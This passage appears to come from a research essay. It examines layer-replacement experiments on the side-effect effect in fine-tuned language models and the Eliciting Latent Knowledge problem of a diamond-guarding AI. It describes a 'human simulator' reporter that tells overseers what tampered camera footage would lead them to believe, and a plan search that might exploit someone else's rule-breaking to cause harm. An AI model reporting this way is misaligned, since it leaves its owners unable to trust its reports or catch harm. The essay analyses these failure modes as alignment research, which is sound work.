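For each scenario, Raimondi and colleagues ran the pretrained model and recorded its activity at one layer. They substituted this for the fine-tuned model's activity at the same layer, then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. They repeated this for every layer. At the best layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. They conclude that the effect is located in a small set of middle-to-late layers, and that replacing the activity at a single layer can remove it.

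The result does not support so precise a conclusion because, as the equation shows, replacing $h^{(l)}$ replaces every contribution from $c_1$ to $c_l$, not just the last one. For example, when the replacement is at layer 11 of Llama 8B's 32 layers, the pretrained model runs about the first third of the layers and the fine-tuned model runs the rest. If the gap disappears, the fine-tuned later layers evidently cannot produce it from the pretrained model's output at layer 11. The changes they rely on could be in any of the earlier layers, or spread across all of them.

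Some drop in the gap was also to be expected between the earliest and latest replacements. A replacement at the very start changes almost nothing, so the gap stays at its fine-tuned size, while one at the very end leaves almost nothing of the fine-tuned model, so the gap should be close to the pretrained model's small gap.

A gap of zero also does not show that the combined model still judges intention sensibly. The later layers receive input unlike any they received in training, and a model that rated every scenario 5 would also have no gap. Raimondi and colleagues report the gap after the replacement but not the two averages, which would help to rule this out. In Llama and Gemma, the smallest gap was below the pretrained model's own (0.24 and 0.51). This could be because the researchers picked the lowest value from dozens of layers, or because the combined model had become less responsive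 to the stories.

Their other evidence for a location is that activity in the middle-to-late layers differed more between harmful and helpful scenarios after fine-tuning. But any model that processes the stories accurately should represent a baby's death differently from a benefit, so the difference may have nothing to do with judging intention. A more informative test would replace only one layer's contribution, $c_l$, and leave the earlier ones unchanged, or put the fine-tuned model's activity into the pretrained model to see whether the gap appears.

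Raimondi and colleagues report that average scores on four general benchmarks fell by only about one percentage point after the replacement. In Mistral, however, individual scores changed substantially in opposite directions. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, fell from 0.56 to 0.46, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 0.53 to 0.59. The pretrained Mistral scored 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.59 on MMLU. The combined model had therefore moved most of the way back to the pretrained one, as one would expect if the procedure replaces much of the fine-tuned model's processing rather than one faulty part.

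### Whether to call it a bias

Raimondi and colleagues call the side-effect effect a moral bias and treat removing it as a repair. This assumes the bias account, on which "intentionally" is purely descriptive. If evaluation is part of what the word means, as most of the evidence on people suggests, the fine-tuned models learned to use it more like English speakers do, and the replacement made them worse at using it. A developer might still want a model without the effect, for example to help a court that defines intention strictly as purpose, but it would be simpler and safer to ask the model whether Bill was *trying* to kill babies.

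If a model's gap were much larger than people's on the same scenarios, it would be harder to defend, because the model could be exaggerating a legitimate pattern. To show that Gemma 27B does this, researchers would need ratings of all 80 scenarios from far more than 22 people. They would also need to vary details that should not matter, such as whether Bill is generally pleasant, because such details somewhat bias people's judgments of intention.

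Researchers who score models on causal judgment and those who study models' biases have conflicting goals. A model with no side-effect effect would give the same answer about the executive who harms the environment and the board that helps it. Raimondi and colleagues would count this as a success, but the model would get one of the two answers wrong under BIG-Bench Hard's scoring.

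## Would an AI that reports in human terms inherit human values

Benchmark stories tell readers what happened, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of people who read the same text. No such comparison is possible for events that nobody saw. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explore this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. (The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, published their work.)

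The system controls more devices than its owner could operate. It uses a predictor, a model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. The system compares many plans and chooses one whose forecast footage people would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage alone. The footage might look perfect even though a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

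However, the predictor has to account for the swap or the tampering to forecast the footage correctly, so its calculations contain information that the owner needs. Christiano and colleagues call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagine adding a reporter, a part that takes in the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on situations simple enough that people can answer the questions confidently, and hope that it also answers correctly when people cannot tell.

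### Two reporters with the same score

Two very different reporters, a direct translator and a human simulator, could do equally well in this training. The predictor might keep track of what occupies each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's calculations and picks the human description that fits. A human simulator uses only the plan and the footage to work out what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has taken the diamond and made the camera show it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports it safe.

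In the training situations, people can tell what happened, so both reporters are always right. If people mislabel some situations, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favor the direct translator, such as rewarding simpler or faster reporters, but for each one they could imagine a case in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found possible failures in the main families of proposals. For example, developers could reward reporters whose answers change when the diamond disappears but the footage stays the same. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person watching the footage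 would think possible.

Researchers still use the distinction, for example to motivate a method for preparing language models for stricter oversight (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues built something like a reporter. They trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Such a model can fail to put a concept into words even when the activations contain it, a problem that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines.

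### From human answers to human norms

The human simulator goes wrong when people lack information. Readers of the stories about causes and intentions had the relevant information, yet their answers changed depending on a rule or on how good or bad an outcome was. Together, these experiments and the vault example suggest the following argument.

1. A reporter learns to use words like "cause" and "intentionally" from people's answers.
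2. Some of those answers depend on an evaluation, even when people know all the facts.
3. A reporter that matches the answers must vary its own answers with the same evaluation.
4. It therefore carries human norms into what look like factual reports.

This argument is inferred from two separate bodies of work, and none of the experiments tests it on a reporter. The second premise is well supported for judgments about causes, intentions and the true self, but there is no reason to think it applies to whether a diamond is on a pedestal. The third holds only as far as the reporter's judgments match people's. Some of the fine-tuned models that Raimondi and colleagues tested did not match them, so a reporter might inherit a weaker or stronger version of the human pattern.

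It may seem that a perfect direct translator would escape the argument, since it works from the predictor's information rather than from what people believe. Whether it does depends on what the words mean. Let $f$ stand for the facts about an accident, which the predictor represents, and $n$ for the norms that people apply. People who know the facts give the answer

$$h = g(f, n)$$

On the competence account, $g$ *is* the concept of cause. A direct translator has to express the facts in human concepts, so it has to compute $g$, which requires the norm $n$. Leaving out $n$ would be a mistranslation, like calling a train late without checking when it was due.

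Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which the human concept is defective. People believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the predictor represents viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word for. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the reporter should say that miasma was absent. They do not consider this a fair test of a reporter, because the human concept is too poor to settle the right answer. But the example shows that translating into human terms means using the concepts people have.

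On the bias account, the concept of cause is some function $c(f)$ that does not depend on norms, and blame distorts people's answers away from it. A perfect direct translator would output $c(f)$, but training would penalize it in the cases where people are biased, while a reporter that matched the labels would copy their error. Collecting more labels would not help much, because a majority vote removes careless slips but not mistakes that most people share.

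On the ambiguity account, which Samland and Waldmann defend, the reporter could instead correctly answer a question about who is accountable, and mislead an owner who thought she had asked about the mechanism. On the pragmatic account, the reporter would learn to choose words for what they convey, including blame.

An AI could report in human terms without wanting anything. To answer as people do, it only has to represent what they forbid, much as a tourist can learn which gestures are rude without caring about them. It would inherit human values in the sense that they affect its answers, but it would not necessarily act on them.

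It is harder to say whose values these would be. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that everyone who labels the data has the same model of the world. They suggest that if people understand different things, each person can label the cases they understand. That makes sense for questions about camera software, but it does not help with the true self of Mark, the Christian who is attracted to men, because liberals and conservatives disagree about it after reading the same story. A reporter trained on their answers would reflect the mix of people the developer happened to hire.

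### An accident that needs two acts

Suppose two guards, Ana and Ben, each open a door of the vault. With both doors open, a draft knocks over the pedestal and the diamond cracks, but one open door would have been harmless. In one version, both guards are allowed to open their doors. In the other, the rules forbid Ana from opening hers.

| Question | Both may open their doors | Only Ben may open his |
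|---|---|---|
| Would the diamond have cracked if Ana had kept her door shut? | No | No |
| Would it have cracked if Ben had kept his door shut? | No | No |
| Did Ana cause the damage? | People disagree | Yes |
| Did Ben cause the damage? | People disagree | No |

The answers in the first two rows follow from the story. Those in the last two are predictions based on the experiment with Alice and Zoe's logins, in which most readers named only the rule-breaker when there was one, but disagreed about a bad outcome when nobody had broken a rule.

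The doors, the draft and the pedestal are the same in both versions, but a reporter that answers the last question as people do will change its answer about Ben because of a rule about Ana.

If the owner asks what caused the damage, the answer "Ana" may be useful, since her door was supposed to stay shut anyway. The answer about Ben is more dangerous, because the owner could take it to mean that his door made no difference, when locking either door would have saved the diamond.

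The problem could be worse if the vault's AI system takes Ben's place. Suppose the system opens a ventilation shaft, as it is allowed to do, while a guard has left a door open against the rules. People asked whether the system caused the damage might well say that the guard did. If developers reject only those plans for which the reporter answers "Yes, the system would cause damage," the search could settle on plans that do harm by relying on someone else to break a rule, even if the system is not malicious. This is speculation, and people who knew that the system had timed its action to coincide with the guard's mistake would presumably judge it more harshly.

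### Whether unambiguous questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to what they call narrow elicitation. A reporter fails only if it gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They set aside borderline cases, such as a diamond whose atoms someone replaces one by one over many years.

They think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can decide the difficult questions later. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

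This is a good reply to much of the inheritance argument. An owner who can find out whether the diamond is on the pedestal can reject the worst plans without asking who caused what. Christiano and colleagues also point out that such questions are not about what an AI system is "trying" to do, so they avoid the difficulties with intention.

However, people can find a question unambiguous even when their answer depends on a norm. A developer who kept only the questions on which people largely agree would still ask whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Requiring questions to be about something concrete in the outside world, as Christiano and colleagues usually do, helps more.

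Their own main question is partly about causes, since they want to understand "the causal history behind 'humans look safe.'" Footage that seems to show healthy people might be accurate. It might also result from a faulty camera, a moving picture, machines that look human, actors trained to seem happy, or people whose brain cells are controlled by tiny computers.

An owner can tell most of these possibilities apart without picking one factor as *the* cause. She needs to know what was in front of the camera and whether the footage would have looked different if people had been harmed. Neither answer obviously depends on norms.

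The actors are a harder case. Parents also train children to smile at guests, and whether people call some training education or manipulation may depend partly on whether they approve of it. Christiano and colleagues do not expect narrow elicitation to detect subtle manipulation. Their example is an advertisement designed so carefully that, five years after watching it, a viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They would compare this viewer with the people the viewer might have become after watching other advertisements, most of whom would think the paperclips a bad idea. The comparison covers only possible lives that look equally good to the viewer beforehand. It therefore relies openly on the viewer's values, whereas a word like "caused" can hide them.

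They describe the innocent case as one in which people live normal lives and the sensors work normally. Bear and Knobe found that people's idea of what is normal is partly an idea of what is good. A reporter that learned the word "normal" from people might therefore be less likely to flag an unusual change that people would welcome, such as a whole town giving up television, than an equally unusual change for the worse. That is a guess, but developers could test it.

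Christiano and colleagues also give an example that suggests a way around such problems, in which someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one. They care less about whether the reporter calls it the same chair than about whether the reporter correctly explains why the chair looks the same, either because nobody touched it or because someone chose a lookalike. Similarly, an owner can ask whether a strawberry grew on a plant that came from another strawberry's seed, rather than whether it is *really* a strawberry. Asking about history avoids the influence that values can have on judgments of sameness, as when people say that a conference keeps more of its identity if it improves.

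### Extending a concept to new cases

Values might also affect how people use words that seem value-free. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people revise their concepts when they meet a situation the concepts do not fit, and that these revisions depend on their values. Purely factual training questions contain no information about those values. A system could therefore learn people's present concepts from such questions without being able to predict how people would extend them.

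For example, the organizers of a paragliding event might divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed. If a foreign pilot arrives with a great deal of experience but no local license, the organizers can classify this pilot in more than one way, and they will choose by considering what the distinction is for.

A more formal version of the argument starts with a hypothetical training method that has two guarantees. The reporter it produces never answers "yes" when the truth is "no," and it always gives at least one correct "yes" beyond the cases that people could label on their own. If developers could keep adding the new case to the training data and retraining, they would eventually have a reporter that answered correctly in every case, however strange. It would have learned from a limited set of factual questions how to apply "the diamond is in the vault" even to situations that would make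 people rethink what they meant. That seems incredible, which is the reason for concluding that no method can offer both guarantees. This is not a proof, because the result is surprising but not contradictory. The essay mentions that Alex Flint was working toward a proof of related claims.

On this argument, a reporter designed to stop answering when a situation becomes too unfamiliar would need information about people's values to stop in the right place. Suppose a robotic surgeon turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs work perfectly, but its body cannot use any food on Earth, so it will starve. If the robot does the same to a diamond, the owner will not mind. Moving or rotating either one is harmless. A reporter that has never encountered a mirror-image object would have to work out that this change matters for the dog's health but not for whether the diamond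 is in the vault.

Critics reply that a reporter need not classify every case. It can answer "ambiguous," and the system can choose plans for which the answer is clearly "yes." The reporter could also decline to answer when a situation breaks the patterns in its training data. For example, if every licensed pilot in the data was experienced and every unlicensed one was not, the foreign pilot would break the pattern. Defenders of the argument respond that every situation is new in some way, and that deciding which differences matter requires knowing people's values.

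A more serious objection is that the argument starts with cases in which the question has an objective answer, but draws its hard-to-believe conclusion about cases in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. If developers kept to the original cases, repeated training would at best produce a reporter that answered all the clear questions, which is not hard to believe.

Critics also doubt the repeated training. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, the chance of 100 error-free rounds would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A reporter's own answers also cannot add information that was not already in the data. Defenders accept this last point but reply that nobody knows how much the original data reveal about human concepts.

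The formal argument is weak, and the dog may be a weaker example than it looks. "Healthy" describes how well a body functions, and "in the vault" describes a location. A reporter could get both cases right without knowing what people value in dogs or diamonds, if it had learned that healthy animals can live on the food around them. The foreign pilot is a better example because the facts about the pilot do not determine how the organizers should extend their scheme.

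The argument also assumes that the training questions contain no information about values, which is probably false if they include questions about causes and intentions. A reporter trained on people's answers about thousands of accidents could infer a lot about what those people permit. That would help with familiar cases, such as those involving doors and pens, but probably not with unfamiliar ones, such as mirror-image dogs.

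### Asking about the facts separately

The simplest remedy is to ask about dependence instead of causes, such as whether the diamond would have cracked if Ben had kept his door shut. There is some evidence that people can answer such questions without being influenced by norms, which would give developers better training data. *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* reports that norms affected people's answers to a causal question about a person, but not to one about a part of the mechanism. David Danks and colleagues also found that moral considerations do not influence some types of causal thinking. But people rate a malfunctioning part as more of a cause, so even questions about objects should be about what would have happened without them.

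Questions about dependence can mislead too. If one open door had been enough to crack the diamond, it would have cracked without Ana's act, and also without Ben's. Those two answers might suggest that neither door mattered, so someone also has to ask what would have happened with both doors shut. With $k$ factors that can each be present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations, more than a million for 20 factors. A complete account would also include the weight of the pedestal and the force of gravity. People have to choose which factors to discuss, and norms help them choose. If the questions are separate, the owner still has to choose, but she can do it herself.

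To assess intention, developers can ask what someone foresaw and what they were aiming at. Guglielmo and Malle's *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* suggests that people can report foresight separately, even when the act is immoral.

Ordinary words for mental states may bring the problem back, however. Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, argue that moral judgment affects everyday psychology generally, not just the concept of intentional action. People's answers about what the chairman knew suggest that it affects even how they use "know".

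More concrete questions may work better, such as whether anyone told the chairman about the effect before he decided, or whether he would have chosen an equally profitable program that lacked the effect and cost ten dollars less. When Cova, Dupoux and Jacob asked people to predict a choice of this kind, most readers of both stories gave the same answer. No single plain question can replace the original one about the true self.

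### Stating the norm and swapping it

Sometimes the owner does want to know what was at fault. The reporter could then state the norm behind its answer, for example that Ana's door caused the damage *given the rule that it should stay shut*. An owner who thinks the rule is foolish could discount the answer. This works best for written rules. People may not realize which norms affected their answers, so they could not label the training data with them. Few readers of the festival story would cite the green cap as a reason for calling the smoker a cause.

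Developers could look for unstated norms by giving the reporter pairs of cases that differ only in a norm and comparing its answers. A norm shouldn't affect whether an outcome depended on an action, so a change in that answer would indicate a mistake. If the reporter changed its answer about what caused the outcome, the developers would learn how much the norm mattered but not whether it should.

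A model is in one way easier to test than a person, because developers can run it on each version from a fresh start. But they still have to keep the other facts the same. If the rules forbid Ana from opening her door, the predictor may predict that she will open it more cautiously, which could change the draft as well as the verdict.

Comparisons could also improve the training data, since they reduced the influence of irrelevant rules in Güver and Kneer's study. Christiano and colleagues suggest reducing mistakes in general by training an AI critic to point out how a person's answer might be wrong. Such a critic could ask someone who blames Ana whether they would say the same if the rules had allowed both doors to be open. This would help people correct a mistake if the bias account is right, but it could push them to give up a correct use of the word "cause" if the competence account is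 right.

These remedies deal with the influence of norms, but they do not turn a human simulator into a direct translator. Suppose a thief has hidden the cracked diamond behind a picture of an intact one. If the owner asks whether the diamond would have been safe with Ben's door shut, the human simulator will answer that it is safe already.
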